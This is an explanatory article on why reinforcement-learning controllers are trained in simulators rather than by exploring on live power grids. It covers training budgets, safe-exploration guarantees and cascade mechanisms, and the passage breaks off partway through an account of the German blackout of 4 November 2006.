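# Why learning controllers do not explore on operating power grids

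## Exploration, resets and how a power grid is run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by acting on it and observing what follows. Since about 1999, power engineers have studied it as a way to damp oscillations, hold voltages steady or steer power away from overloaded lines on electricity grids. Almost all of this work has used simulated grids. Researchers usually say this is because the program must try actions whose effects it does not yet know, and nobody should allow that on a grid while people depend on it for power.

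*Exploration* means trying such actions to learn from the results. *Live exploration* is exploration by a learning controller on a grid that is serving customers. Most people who work on the subject consider live exploration out of the question, and they tend to state this in their papers in one sentence, without elaborating. The argument against it draws about equally on machine learning and power engineering.

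### The learning loop

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes reinforcement learning as a loop. At each time step the learning program, or *agent*, receives an observation of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the *reward*, that scores what just happened. On a grid, the observation could be line currents and voltages, the action could be to open a line, and the reward could be a negative number that grows with the worst overload. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time, usually measured as a discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

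Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the discounted sum to expect after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. With exact Q-values, the best policy would be to always take the action with the highest Q in the grid's current state. But the agent starts with rough estimates that improve only as results come in. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it could settle on a mediocre one and never collect the data that would reveal a better one.

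The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule. With probability ε, the agent picks at random from all available actions. Otherwise, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. At ε = 0.1, one decision in ten is random on average. The random choice does not depend on what the agent has learned, so any particular harmful action is as likely to be picked as any harmless one. More refined methods direct exploration towards states and actions on which the agent has little data. This can be far more efficient, but it does not by itself make exploration safer, because the effects of those actions are still poorly known.

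In principle, a learning controller cannot avoid exploration. The standard proof that Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, converges on the best policy assumes that the agent tries every action repeatedly in every state. On a power grid, that would include taking the most harmful switching action when the grid is least able to withstand it. Practical algorithms work with less exploration than the proof assumes, but they still need a great many trials.

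Those trials usually come in *episodes*, training runs that each go from a starting state to a failure or a time limit. A *reset* then returns the environment to a chosen starting state for the next episode. Much current research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes its episodes as sequences of grid states five minutes apart, which end as soon as any customer load or generator loses its connection. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses the same simulator, caps each episode at 200 steps and ends it early if unresolved overloads bring the grid down. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) calls such training "optimistic",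 because the simulator always permits the grid to fail and the only consequence for the agent is a lower reward.

### Balance, limits and spare margin

A real grid has two layers. The transmission grid carries bulk power from generators towards towns and cities at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts. The distribution grid then delivers it to homes and businesses at lower voltages. A *system operator* is the organisation responsible for keeping one of these grids within its limits in real time. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes each interconnected region, with all its generators, lines and customers, as essentially one large machine.

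Storage is still small relative to demand, so generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency stays at 60 hertz in North America (50 in Europe) when supply matches demand, rises when there is too much generation and falls when there is too little. According to FERC, a large generator failing in Kentucky can make the frequency dip from Miami to Toronto. The momentum of spinning turbines slows the fall within milliseconds, and speed governors on other generators raise their output within a fraction of a second, before any human operator could respond. If the frequency still drops very low, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system.

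Current and voltage also have *operating limits*. Current heats a line, making it stretch and sag, possibly into a tree. Each line therefore has a thermal rating, often with a higher emergency rating that applies for only two or four hours. Voltage can collapse uncontrollably if it falls too low, or arc across insulation if it rises too high. Stability limits cap the power that lines may carry so that generators stay synchronized after a fault. Instability can develop in anything from milliseconds to minutes.

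These limits interact because power spreads over every available path according to the physics of the network, so nobody can send it down a chosen line. If a line opens, its flow moves at once to the remaining lines and may overload some of them. *Protection relays* measure current, voltage and other quantities, and when they detect a fault or a dangerous condition, they trip circuit breakers to take the affected equipment out of service, without waiting for anyone's approval. A learning controller on a working grid would operate alongside thousands of these relays, and a poor action could trigger some of them before the controller's next time step.

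Operators follow the *N-1 criterion*, which requires the grid to stay within limits after a *contingency*, the sudden loss of any single element. Because a contingency can happen at any time, operators must arrange the grid in advance to survive one. Afterward, according to FERC, they have at most 30 minutes to bring the system back within normal limits and to a condition in which it could withstand the next contingency. Most areas keep enough margin for two or more simultaneous losses.

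Suppose an exploring agent opens a line and causes no overload or voltage problem, and no customer is affected. The action may still have used up the margin that would have covered a lightning strike ten minutes later. Under a reward that scores only present overloads, the trial would count as harmless. The basic rules of Learning to Run a Power Network, RTE's simulated contests, have this gap because, as van der Sar and colleagues point out, they do not account for contingencies, although later contests added an opponent that disconnects lines. Real transmission operators follow a stricter rule that requires them to plan for contingencies.

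*Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes that an operator, or a controller in the operator's place, can make: switching lines, reconfiguring substations, adjusting voltage settings and changing the output of generators. It also shows why learning is attractive to operators. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, expected solar parks to overload part of its 110-kilovolt grid in the north of the Netherlands. Seven controllable substations gave about 200 possible layouts with one substation changed, 15,000 with two and 600,000 with three. At one second per power-flow calculation, a full search would take days to weeks. In a modelled scenario of the near future, a controller that picked the best single change at each moment could not clear the overloads, but a simple reinforcement-learning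 agent, which plans over a stretch of time, cleared them completely by changing two or three substations.

### From a warning in 2004 to general practice

The question of where the agent should do its learning goes back at least to 2004, when Ernst, Glavic and Wehenkel, in *Power Systems Stability Control*, distinguished two modes. In the on-line mode the agent interacts with the real power system, and in the off-line mode it interacts with a simulation model. (Usage has since shifted. In current machine learning "offline" mostly means learning from a fixed set of recorded data, with no further interaction even with a simulator.)

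They saw advantages in the on-line mode. It needs no model, which helps when a phenomenon is hard to simulate, and the agent can keep adapting as the grid changes. The main drawback they named is that the agent starts with no experience of controlling the system and may endanger its stability. They proposed training the agent in simulation first. It can then keep learning on the real system, or engineers can install the finished policy with learning switched off.

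Both of their case studies used a simulated system of four generators, each producing about 700 megawatts. In the off-line study, the agent learned to operate a dynamic brake, a large resistor that absorbs surplus power after a short circuit and so helps keep the generators in step. It went through 1,000 scenarios, each with a short circuit of random length. It made a decision every tenth of a second with ε at 0.1, so it drew an action at random about once a second. In some scenarios the generators still fell out of step, and the agent then received a reward of −1,000 and stopped interacting with the system until someone reset it.

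In the on-line study, the agent controlled a device that adjusts the reactance of a transmission line and can damp swings in the power flowing through it. The agent used only a measurement available at the device, as it would have to in the field, and ε was just 0.01. The grid was the same four-generator simulation, with its settings changed so that the power on the line oscillated constantly unless damped. After ten minutes of learning, the swings were still very large and the agent's actions looked almost random. After an hour the damping had begun to work well, and after ten hours the swings were much smaller. Ten minutes of near-random control is harmless in a simulation, but on a working line it is the danger Ernst and colleagues had described. A low ε does little to prevent it, because the action an untrained agent ranks highest is not much better than a guess.

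The warning was therefore about agents with no prior training. It does not rule out an agent that has trained on a model and keeps learning gradually on the real grid.

By 2017 the objection had become broader. That year, *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Power System Decision and Control* (Glavic, Fonteneau and Ernst) reviewed nearly forty journal papers on problems ranging from voltage control and electricity markets to restoring a grid after a blackout. In every paper, the learner learned its policy from a model of the system. The survey offers two explanations. Designers of grid controls put safety and reliability first, and use only techniques they fully understand and can rely on to work. Exploration would also be dangerous at any stage of training, not only at the start, if the learner interacted directly with the system. In the design the survey recommends, a learning module explores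 on a model, while a separate execution module on the real grid always takes the best-ranked action and receives an updated policy from time to time. Events on the real grid become new scenarios for the model.

Even so, Glavic and colleagues expected most applications to eventually learn on a model first and then improve on the real system. They expected *safe exploration* methods, which aim to keep limit violations rare or absent during learning, to make the second stage acceptable.

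Practice has not moved that far. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Diao, Wang and colleagues presented Grid Mind, a well-known voltage controller that learned from what they call massive offline simulations. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) still describes the field's standard set-up as an agent interacting with a simulator. Other recent work drops the interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Distribution-Grid Protection* (2026) trains a relay controller on a fixed set of precomputed simulations. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) presents learning from historical records as the answer to the risk of exploration, but notes that value estimates can be badly wrong for actions not in the records.

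The closest thing to a dissenting view comes from outside the public grid. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) concludes from work on a controller in a real research factory that online learning there "appears feasible", provided that exploration is safe and learning needs few samples. Exploration is much less risky in a test factory with its own safety constraints than on a transmission grid, and the paper also predicts further difficulties in factories that have to produce.

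This record is weaker evidence that live exploration is dangerous than its uniformity suggests. Simulation is also cheaper and easier to configure, as Viebahn and colleagues note, and most researchers have no grid to experiment on. They would have worked in simulators whether or not live exploration was dangerous, so the danger has to be established with other evidence.

### What "ruled out" can mean

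Some of the confusion comes from the word "cannot". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the need for offline methods by saying that a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments and a network controller cannot deliberately overload a production backbone to learn better routing. Both are physically possible, but nobody could defend doing them. Saying that live exploration is "ruled out" on power grids might mean that it is physically impossible, that some rule forbids it, or that the risk makes it unjustifiable. Each of these claims needs a different kind of support.

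A single trial of a learning controller on an operating grid is physically possible. Someone could connect an agent to a circuit breaker, and system operators already disturb working grids on purpose in planned live tests. It is more plausible that a whole training run is physically impossible, because it needs a reset after every failure. Whether exploration is prohibited depends on the country, the layer of the grid and the year, and a regulator can lift a prohibition. Exploration may also be prohibited indirectly, since a rule that requires operators to study an action before taking it would exclude most exploration without mentioning learning.

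Whether the risk is justifiable depends on how the harm that trials might do compares with what they would teach beyond the best alternative way of learning the same thing. The answer could differ between opening a major transmission line and slightly adjusting a voltage setting on one rural feeder, and it could change as simulators or safe exploration methods improve. Most researchers seem to have this sense in mind.

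The case against live exploration has several premises. Learning a useful policy takes a great many trials, and safe exploration cannot guarantee that every trial stays within operating limits. One bad action can start a *cascade*, a sequence of outages in which each helps to cause the next. Nobody can reset a real grid after a failed trial. The expected cost of failures is greater than what live learning could save. Under reliability rules, operators must know the likely effect of an action before they take it, and whoever ran the experiment would face liability for an outage. Finally, training data and evidence of safety can come from other sources.

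## How much trial and error learning takes, and what safe exploration guarantees

The first argument against live exploration is the number of trials needed to learn a useful policy. If it took only a few dozen, operators could study each one beforehand, as they do for other planned tests. Benchmark papers from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of the real number because they report how long agents trained and how soon the simulated grid failed.

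### Training budgets in grid time

In Grid2Op, an agent normally makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At that rate, ten million decisions would take about 95 years. At ε = 0.05, the agent would take about 14 random actions a day, or half a million over 95 years.

Simulators run much faster than real time, which makes these figures easy to overlook. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, trained an agent to schedule 54 generators on a test grid with 118 buses (a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect). Training took 20 million half-hour steps, or about 1,140 years of grid time. A single workstation finished it in under nine minutes by simulating 256 copies of the grid side by side, whereas an operator has only one grid, which runs in real time.

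Other methods need far fewer steps. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) compared several on a 14-bus grid. One was based on AlphaZero, a program known from chess and Go that searches through simulated moves before choosing one, and it trained for about 40 million steps. Another was a tuned version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, with some hand-written rules added. It needed only about 100,000 steps and kept the grid running for 92% of a 28-day test, compared with 93% for the basic AlphaZero agent. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) also reports learning curves on small grids that levelled off by 100,000 steps. The agents in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* (2023) trained for 10,000 steps on a grid of five substations,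 although that count excludes the steps on which they did not act.

| Task | Source | Steps | Step length | Time on one real grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, 5 substations | *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization* | 10,000 | 5 minutes | at least 35 days |
| Switching, 14 buses, PPO with added rules | Zetto and colleagues | 100,000 | 5 minutes | 347 days |
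| Data-centre microgrid | Pan and colleagues | 1 million | 5 minutes | 9.5 years |
| Flexible demand, 33-bus distribution grid | Pan and colleagues | 3 million | 30 minutes | 171 years |
| Switching, 14 buses, AlphaZero | Zetto and colleagues | 40 million | 5 minutes | 380 years |
| Generator scheduling, 118 buses | Pan and colleagues | 20 million | 30 minutes | 1,140 years |

Learning may not need the centuries these figures suggest. Simulated steps use almost no resources, so researchers have little reason to limit them. One method also used 400 times as many steps as another to get similar results, which suggests that many of those steps were unnecessary.

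But the short runs come from very small grids, and a learner can learn more from 100,000 steps in a simulator than from 100,000 on a real grid. Zetto and colleagues could draw on 1,004 different scenarios of 28 days each, about 77 years of varied conditions. On one real grid, 100,000 steps would take 347 days, and the learner would see at most one winter and perhaps none of the rare faults that matter most.

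### Ways to need fewer trials

A faster control loop shortens training but doesn't reduce the total number of random actions. At one decision per second, ten million steps take 116 days. At ten per second, the pace of the dynamic brake in Ernst and colleagues' simulations, they take less than 12. With ε = 0.05, the agent would then take about 43,000 random actions a day. That may be tolerable for small electronic adjustments, like those of Ernst and colleagues' line-reactance device, but it is unacceptable for circuit breakers, which are mechanical. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built with several European grid operators, notes that engineers still debate how often operators can switch such equipment without degrading it.

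Pre-training also helps. One of Zetto and colleagues' agents learned to imitate about 50 gigabytes of examples from a brute-force search in the simulator before it began learning by trial and error. It survived 51% of the test, against 40% for a similar agent without pre-training. An agent prepared like this would need live trials only to correct the simulator's errors, so live exploration would take fewer trials but would also add less.

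Researchers can also shrink the set of actions. For the easiest level of RL2Grid, Marchesini and colleagues ranked the possible switching actions by how long the simulated grid kept running when they were used, and kept the best 50. The ranking itself required a lot of trial and error, and took 72 hours on a computer cluster. Removing too many actions can make the agent worse. Zetto and colleagues got their best results when they removed only duplicates, cutting the set from 405 actions to 203. With 82 actions the agent did worse, probably because it had lost some unusual layouts needed during severe congestion.

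Many agents now also stay idle until a line nears its rating, with the threshold set at 95% in RL2Grid. With this rule, PPO's survival on the 14-bus grid rose from 74% to 99% of a month, and that of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, rose from 7% to 86%. The rule has no drawback in a simulator, but on a working grid it would reduce the number of trials while confining them to the moments when the grid has the least margin to absorb a mistake. An operator could instead allow exploration only on quiet days, but the agent would then learn little about the stressed conditions it is supposed to handle.

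### How soon agents fail

Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, measured how long a simulated grid survives an agent that picks its actions at random. Out of a possible 2,017 steps, or one week, the grid lasted on average:

- 1.6 steps (eight minutes) with 14 buses
- 42.6 steps (three and a half hours) with 36 buses
- 13.2 steps (just over an hour) with 118 buses.

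The 36-bus grid probably did better than the 14-bus one because of how its actions are distributed. According to Marchesini and colleagues, a single substation on grids of this size can have more than 65,000 layouts, and the 36-bus grid has only about 67,000 actions in total, so a random agent may spend nearly all its time on one substation.

Training helps a lot on small grids but much less on large ones. In the same tests, plain PPO lasted 1,679 steps on the 14-bus grid and 1,391 on the 36-bus grid, but only 113 steps (less than ten hours) on the 118-bus grid, where a simulated opponent also disconnects lines. On that grid, Dogoulis and Cordy's method, which uses a learned forecast of overloads to shortlist actions, lasted 435 steps, and a specialised program adapted from a contest winner lasted 718. Marchesini and colleagues found the same pattern over month-long episodes. On their larger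 grids, no agent they tested survived more than 29% of the month on average, even with help from operators' rules of thumb.

Trained agents do not always beat simple rules. van der Sar and colleagues report that PPO survived 87% of time steps, far more than an agent that never acts but fewer than a greedy agent that simulates the available actions and takes the best one. In Zetto and colleagues' comparison, the 14-bus grid lasted 847 steps (about three days) with no intervention and 89 steps (seven hours) under a trained DQN agent.

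Real grids do not usually fail within three days of being left alone by one controller, since operators and other controls keep working. The three-day and eight-minute figures are therefore not forecasts for a real grid. The benchmarks' designers made their grids hard to run and included no human operator to step in. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that Grid2Op disconnects a line after an unresolved overload, whereas real operators would go to great lengths to prevent that. An episode can also end because one customer load loses its connection, which is far less serious than a regional blackout.

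Even so, the gap between running for days without intervention and for minutes under random switching is too large to come only from the benchmarks' design, although the two figures are from different papers with different settings. In Marchesini and colleagues' experiments, training starts with 20,000 steps before any learning, which would take 69 days on a real grid. At the failure rate Dogoulis and Cordy measured for random actions on the 118-bus grid, 20,000 steps would include about 1,500 failures.

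### Three kinds of guarantee

Safe exploration is the best response to these numbers. Random agents fail quickly because nothing prevents them from taking terrible actions, which safe exploration is meant to prevent. If it kept every trial within operating limits, the number of trials needed for learning would hardly matter.

Whether it can do this depends on what "safe" means. Most methods use a cost C in addition to the usual reward. In the simplest version, C is 1 at any time step that violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to limit C.

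A guarantee on average limits the expected share of steps with a violation over a run of T steps:

E[ (1/T) · Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the state of the grid at step t, aₜ is the action, and E is the expected value. If d is 0.01, the grid may be outside its limits for 88 hours a year, and those hours could be consecutive.

A guarantee with a stated probability limits how often a run may go wrong:

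P[ Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ d ] ≥ ζ

Here d is the total cost allowed in one run, and ζ is the required probability of staying within it. If each run lasts one day, with d = 0 and ζ = 0.99, violations may still occur on three or four days a year.

A guarantee at every step allows no averaging and no exceptions:

C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ d for every t

Setting d to 0 allows no violations. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) counts limits of this kind among the most common in the field, and among the most challenging because the agent has to respect them during learning as well as afterwards.

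According to Su and colleagues, a limit on the average can suit battery schedules or brief line overloads, but most power-system constraints must hold at every instant. Researchers often use average limits anyway, because standard algorithms handle them more easily.

Even the version that applies at every step leaves out the N-1 margin if C covers only present overloads. Marchesini and colleagues want future benchmarks to check every possible contingency instead of disconnecting lines at random.

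### Violations during training

All three formulas describe a single policy. During training the policy changes with every update, so a guarantee for the final version does not cover earlier versions. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) argues that designers of voltage controllers must reduce unsafe exploration during training as well as make the final policy safe.

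The most common method in power-system research, Lagrangian relaxation, does little about this. It maximizes

J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

where J_R is the expected reward of policy π, J_C is its expected cost and λ is a penalty weight. Training raises λ while the cost is above d and lowers it once the cost is below. This spares the designer from guessing a fixed weight, which is hard to get right: if it is too small the agent ignores the limits, and if it is too large the agent hardly explores. But λ rises only after violations have occurred. On a working grid, the agent would find out where the limits are by crossing them. Su and colleagues confirm that early policies may lie outside the safe region and that later ones can oscillate around its edge.

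Marchesini and colleagues are among the few who report what happens during training. They trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on the 14-bus grid under two sets of constraints, one against cutting off customers or splitting the grid, and the other against overloading lines. The agent often exceeded the constraint limits during training and never learned to control the grid well. Its overloads were more severe than those of agents trained without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suspect that the constraints made the task harder to learn. Their result shows that an agent trained with safety constraints can be more dangerous while it learns than one trained without them. It comes from one algorithm on one small grid, so it does not show that safe exploration always fails.

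More researchers publish violation rates for finished policies. In Pan and colleagues' generator-scheduling task, plain PPO overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations after 20 million training steps. The Lagrangian version reduced this to 6% and eliminated shortfalls in reserve generation, but raised the operating cost from £1.58 million to £3.5 million a day. The Lagrangian version's overload rate rose to 16% when line ratings were lowered by 15%, and to 9% when demand was raised by 15%. Pan and colleagues warn that good results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

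*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports better figures for a different task. Its method reduced the monthly voltage violation ratio from between 0.015 and 0.043 without intervention to below 0.005. This improvement is a good reason to want such a controller, but the ratio is still not zero, and it comes from a finished controller. Live exploration would expose the grid to the violation rate during training, on which there is little published evidence. Su and colleagues call for standard metrics that would include safety compliance.

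### What a stronger guarantee needs

Other methods aim for a guarantee at every step and should not be judged by Lagrangian results. A *shield* checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Projection methods move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Su and colleagues cite a projection-based controller for distribution grids with a safety rate of 100%, and a voltage controller whose safety layer improved compliance even during initial exploration. These results are possible because the designers supplied knowledge that the agent did not have to discover.

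Safe exploration usually requires an accurate model of the grid. A shield has to predict an action's effects to block unsafe ones, and projecting an action onto the safe set requires the set's boundary. Some designs simplify the problem to run fast enough. The original safety layer treats the effect of an action as linear and, for its quickest solution, assumes that at most one constraint is at risk at a time. But on a stressed grid, opening one line can overload several others at once.

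Other methods start from a region that engineers already know to be safe and extend it cautiously. SafeOpt, for example, fits a statistical model to the results so far and tries only settings that look safe even on a pessimistic estimate. It assumes that similar settings have similar effects, which is reasonable for a voltage setting that an agent can change by a fraction of a percent, but much less so for a circuit breaker, which is either open or closed. These methods also need much more computation as the number of variables grows, and Su and colleagues found few applications of them to power systems.

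A shield also needs a safe alternative to the action it blocks. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, the fallback is to do nothing. That works while the grid is healthy, but a grid with an overloaded line may fail if nobody acts. In some states, no available action brings the grid back within its limits. A human operator could serve as the fallback for decisions made every five minutes, but not for emergency controls, which must respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds.

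The same paper contains a rough test of exploration behind a shield, which simulated each action one step ahead and blocked any that would load a line above 98% of its rating. Random actions that passed this check kept a 14-bus grid running for 102 of 200 steps on average, with no outages added. When the experimenters forced a line outage, a trained agent survived 50 steps without the shield and 158 with it, but the average peak loading with the shield was still 114% of a line's rating. The paper is an unfinished draft with placeholder figures, so these numbers deserve little weight. The pattern is still plausible, because the shield looked only one step ahead and could not prevent the outage. The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the grid, an advantage that no shield on a real grid would have.

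### The circularity

On a real grid, the shield's model would differ from the grid. This is a problem for using safe exploration as a substitute for knowledge of the grid, because the guarantee is only as good as the knowledge it is based on.

Suppose a model predicts the loading of the busiest line after an action, and its error is never more than e. A shield that allows only actions with a predicted loading of at most 1 − e will keep the line within its rating. If e is 0.02, a trial can correct the prediction by at most two percentage points, so it adds little information about safety. If e is 0.3, the shield must block every action with a predicted loading above 70%, which may be nearly all of them on a stressed grid. In either case, somebody has to establish e in advance, including for states the grid has never been in. If they set it too low, the guarantee fails in the situations the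 model describes badly, where a trial would have been most informative.

Su and colleagues write that constraints that hold in theory may not hold in deployment, because simulation models differ from real systems. This applies even to the methods they class as able to enforce hard limits, so they recommend adding external safety checks, fallback mechanisms and conservative margins.

The argument has a limit, because an operator may know the constraints well but not the benefits. On a rural feeder, a simple model may be enough to show that every voltage setting within a certain range is safe, but not which setting wastes the least energy. An agent could safely try them all to find out. Methods like SafeOpt can also widen a safe region step by step, so the operator does not need to know the whole region at the start. Safe exploration therefore works for small, smooth adjustments with well-understood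 limits. It is much less useful for switching operations on a transmission grid, where effects are abrupt and depend on the state of the whole network.

### Where safe reinforcement learning fits

Su and colleagues are sympathetic to the field, so their list of unsuitable uses carries some weight. They rule out relay protection because relays must respond within milliseconds to every type of fault in every location, and training cannot be guaranteed to cover them all. They also rule out core grid dispatch, which sets the output of the main generators, because safe reinforcement learning may occasionally breach a constraint there and conventional optimization offers firmer assurances. These judgements apply even to controllers that have finished training, and the case for using one that is still exploring would be weaker.

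Su and colleagues also advise against safe reinforcement learning where engineers have accurate models, since conventional methods are then usually more efficient and reliable, and where data are scarce or unreliable, as in extreme weather. That leaves cases where the model is good enough to support a safety guarantee but not good enough to make learning unnecessary.

Su and colleagues think this middle ground contains some applications and that its limits can change. Their roadmap begins with pilots in microgrids, building energy management and demand response, where mistakes do limited harm. It then moves to voltage regulation and generator dispatch on regional grids, and finally to critical functions such as frequency stability and restoring the system after an outage, in collaboration with system operators. Dispatch appears both among the unsuitable uses and in the second stage of the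 roadmap. They do not explain this directly, but they expect better sensing, algorithms and computing power to make some unsuitable applications feasible.

In their roadmap, Su and colleagues also suggest that a controller could start with a conservative policy and update it from operating data after deployment. They note that some safe methods need pre-training in simulation because they struggle to enforce constraints early in training. They found few examples of learning on real equipment, mainly in buildings, where a bad decision may leave some rooms too warm but is unlikely to affect the neighbours' electricity supply.

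## How one switching action can black out a region

Safe exploration cannot keep every trial within limits without an accurate model, so the case against live exploration depends partly on what a bad trial can do. On a transmission grid, a bad trial can start a cascade. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* that some cascades stop before any customer loses power, while others end in a large blackout.

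### Overloads

Suppose three electrically identical lines, A, B and C, run side by side and bring 1,200 megawatts (MW) into a city, 400 MW each. A and B can carry 700 MW, but C can carry only 500 MW because of older equipment at one end. A controller opens A. Its 400 MW moves to B and C almost instantly, so each now carries 600 MW, which is 120% of C's limit. C's relay disconnects it. B now has to carry all 1,200 MW, or 171% of its limit, so its relay disconnects it too, and the city has lost all three lines.

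Engineers estimate such shifts with line outage distribution factors. Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, give the formula as

F_ℓ(after) ≈ F_ℓ(before) + LODF_ℓ,k · F_k(before)

where F_ℓ is the flow on line ℓ, k is the line that opens, and LODF_ℓ,k is the share of k's flow that moves to ℓ. When A opens, the factor for B is 0.5, and 400 + 0.5 × 400 = 600. When C trips afterwards, the factor for B is 1, and 600 + 1 × 600 = 1,200. The factor has doubled because the network has changed, so what a controller learned about tripping C in the old layout would be wrong in the new one.

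In a meshed grid some factors are negative, which means that opening one line relieves another. Dwivedi and colleagues trained agents to exploit this on a simulated 36-bus grid, with a maximum of 8,062 time steps. The grid lasted an average of 4,734 steps with no action, 5,929 with an agent that had explored at random, and 6,657 with an agent that had used the factors to choose which lines to try. About 90% of that last agent's actions were line removals. Because opening a line can either save a grid or bring it down, someone has to calculate the effect first.

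Operators often have some time to respond to an overload. In Zhou and colleagues' simulator, a line loaded to 150% or more always trips, and a line at 120% has a 40% chance of tripping in each round. They report that outages on real grids tend to come in clusters 10 to 20 minutes apart. That gives an operator who knows what is wrong enough time to reduce the flow. The last stages of a large cascade, however, can take only seconds.

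### Voltage, frequency and oscillations

Voltage problems spread differently. Alternating current carries *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. It largely determines the voltage, which is low in areas with too little reactive power and high in areas with too much. A transmission line produces an amount of reactive power that depends on its voltage and consumes an amount that grows with the square of its current.

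Heavily loaded lines consume more reactive power than they produce. When A opens in the example, the current on B and C rises by half, so each consumes about 2.25 times as much reactive power as before. If nearby generators cannot supply the difference, the voltage falls. Many loads then draw more current to get the same power, which further increases the lines' reactive power consumption and can end in voltage collapse. This may take minutes if the decline is gradual, or seconds after a severe fault.

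Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume, which can push the voltage too high. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes how this can spread from plant to plant. A power plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects because its relay measures too high a voltage. Without that absorption, the voltage at neighbouring plants rises, and their relays disconnect them too. Fast electronic devices can counteract the rise within about 100 milliseconds, and the automatic voltage regulators on large generators need a few hundred. Transformers that adjust their own voltage ratio may act too late, because they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step. So may a person who has to notice the problem, decide what to do and switch something.

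Frequency usually becomes the main threat once a cascade has split the grid into pieces, because some pieces have too little generation and others too much. The European Network of Transmission System Operators for Electricity (ENTSO-E) studied such splits in *Project Inertia Phase II*. The study's criteria for a blackout include a frequency outside 47.5 to 51.5 hertz and an initial change faster than 1 hertz per second. At that rate, the frequency falls from 50 to 47.5 hertz in two and a half seconds, too fast for any operator to act. Every type of generator needs time to change its output, as ENTSO-E has noted elsewhere, so generators can help less when the frequency falls faster. The grid therefore depends on equipment that cuts off customers automatically.

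Switching can also weaken the *damping* of oscillations in which generators in distant regions swing against each other. Damping measures how quickly a swing dies out, and when it is negative, the swing grows. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) gives the blackout in the western United States on 10 August 1996 as the best-known example. A sagging line touched a tree and tripped, and a relay then tripped a second line by mistake. Damping fell from about 8% to 2%. After further line losses, power swings between Oregon and California grew from about 25 MW to 1,600 MW in about 70 seconds.

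### Germany, 4 November 2006

In a clear case from northern Germany, a switching action had the opposite effect to the one operators intended. The official account is *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association that then coordinated continental Europe's transmission operators.

A shipyard asked E.ON Netz, a German operator, to switch off a double-circuit 380-kilovolt line near the river Ems at 01:00 on 5 November so that a cruise ship could pass. E.ON Netz had done this several times before. It and the neighbouring operators RWE TSO and TenneT studied the request, concluded that the grid would be heavily loaded but secure, and reduced the cross-border trading capacity for those hours. The shipyard then asked for the line to be switched off three hours earlier. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed, but told its neighbours only at 19:00 on 4 November, when the trading rules no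 longer allowed the same reduction for the new time.

At about 21:30, E.ON Netz's staff judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion with the line open. They opened its two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. More than 600 MW moved onto a line from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which connected E.ON Netz's grid to RWE's. The current on that line was still within its limit, but the grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. UCTE's simulations later showed that the loss of either of two other lines would have pushed the current above 2,100 amperes, and the relay at the Wehrendorf end would then have tripped the line. The relay at E.ON Netz's end was set to 3,000 amperes. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know about the lower setting at the other end. RWE replied that it had supplied the figures years earlier and had mentioned them again by telephone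 that evening.

From 22:02, the flow on the line rose by about 130 MW, mainly because of normal changes in cross-border exchanges around the hour. At 22:08, RWE asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers decided to couple two busbars at Landesbergen, the heavy conductors to which the substation's lines connect. They expected this to reduce the current by about 80 amperes, but they were in a hurry and did not simulate the switching first. In UCTE's simulation after the event, the coupling increased the current by 67 amperes.

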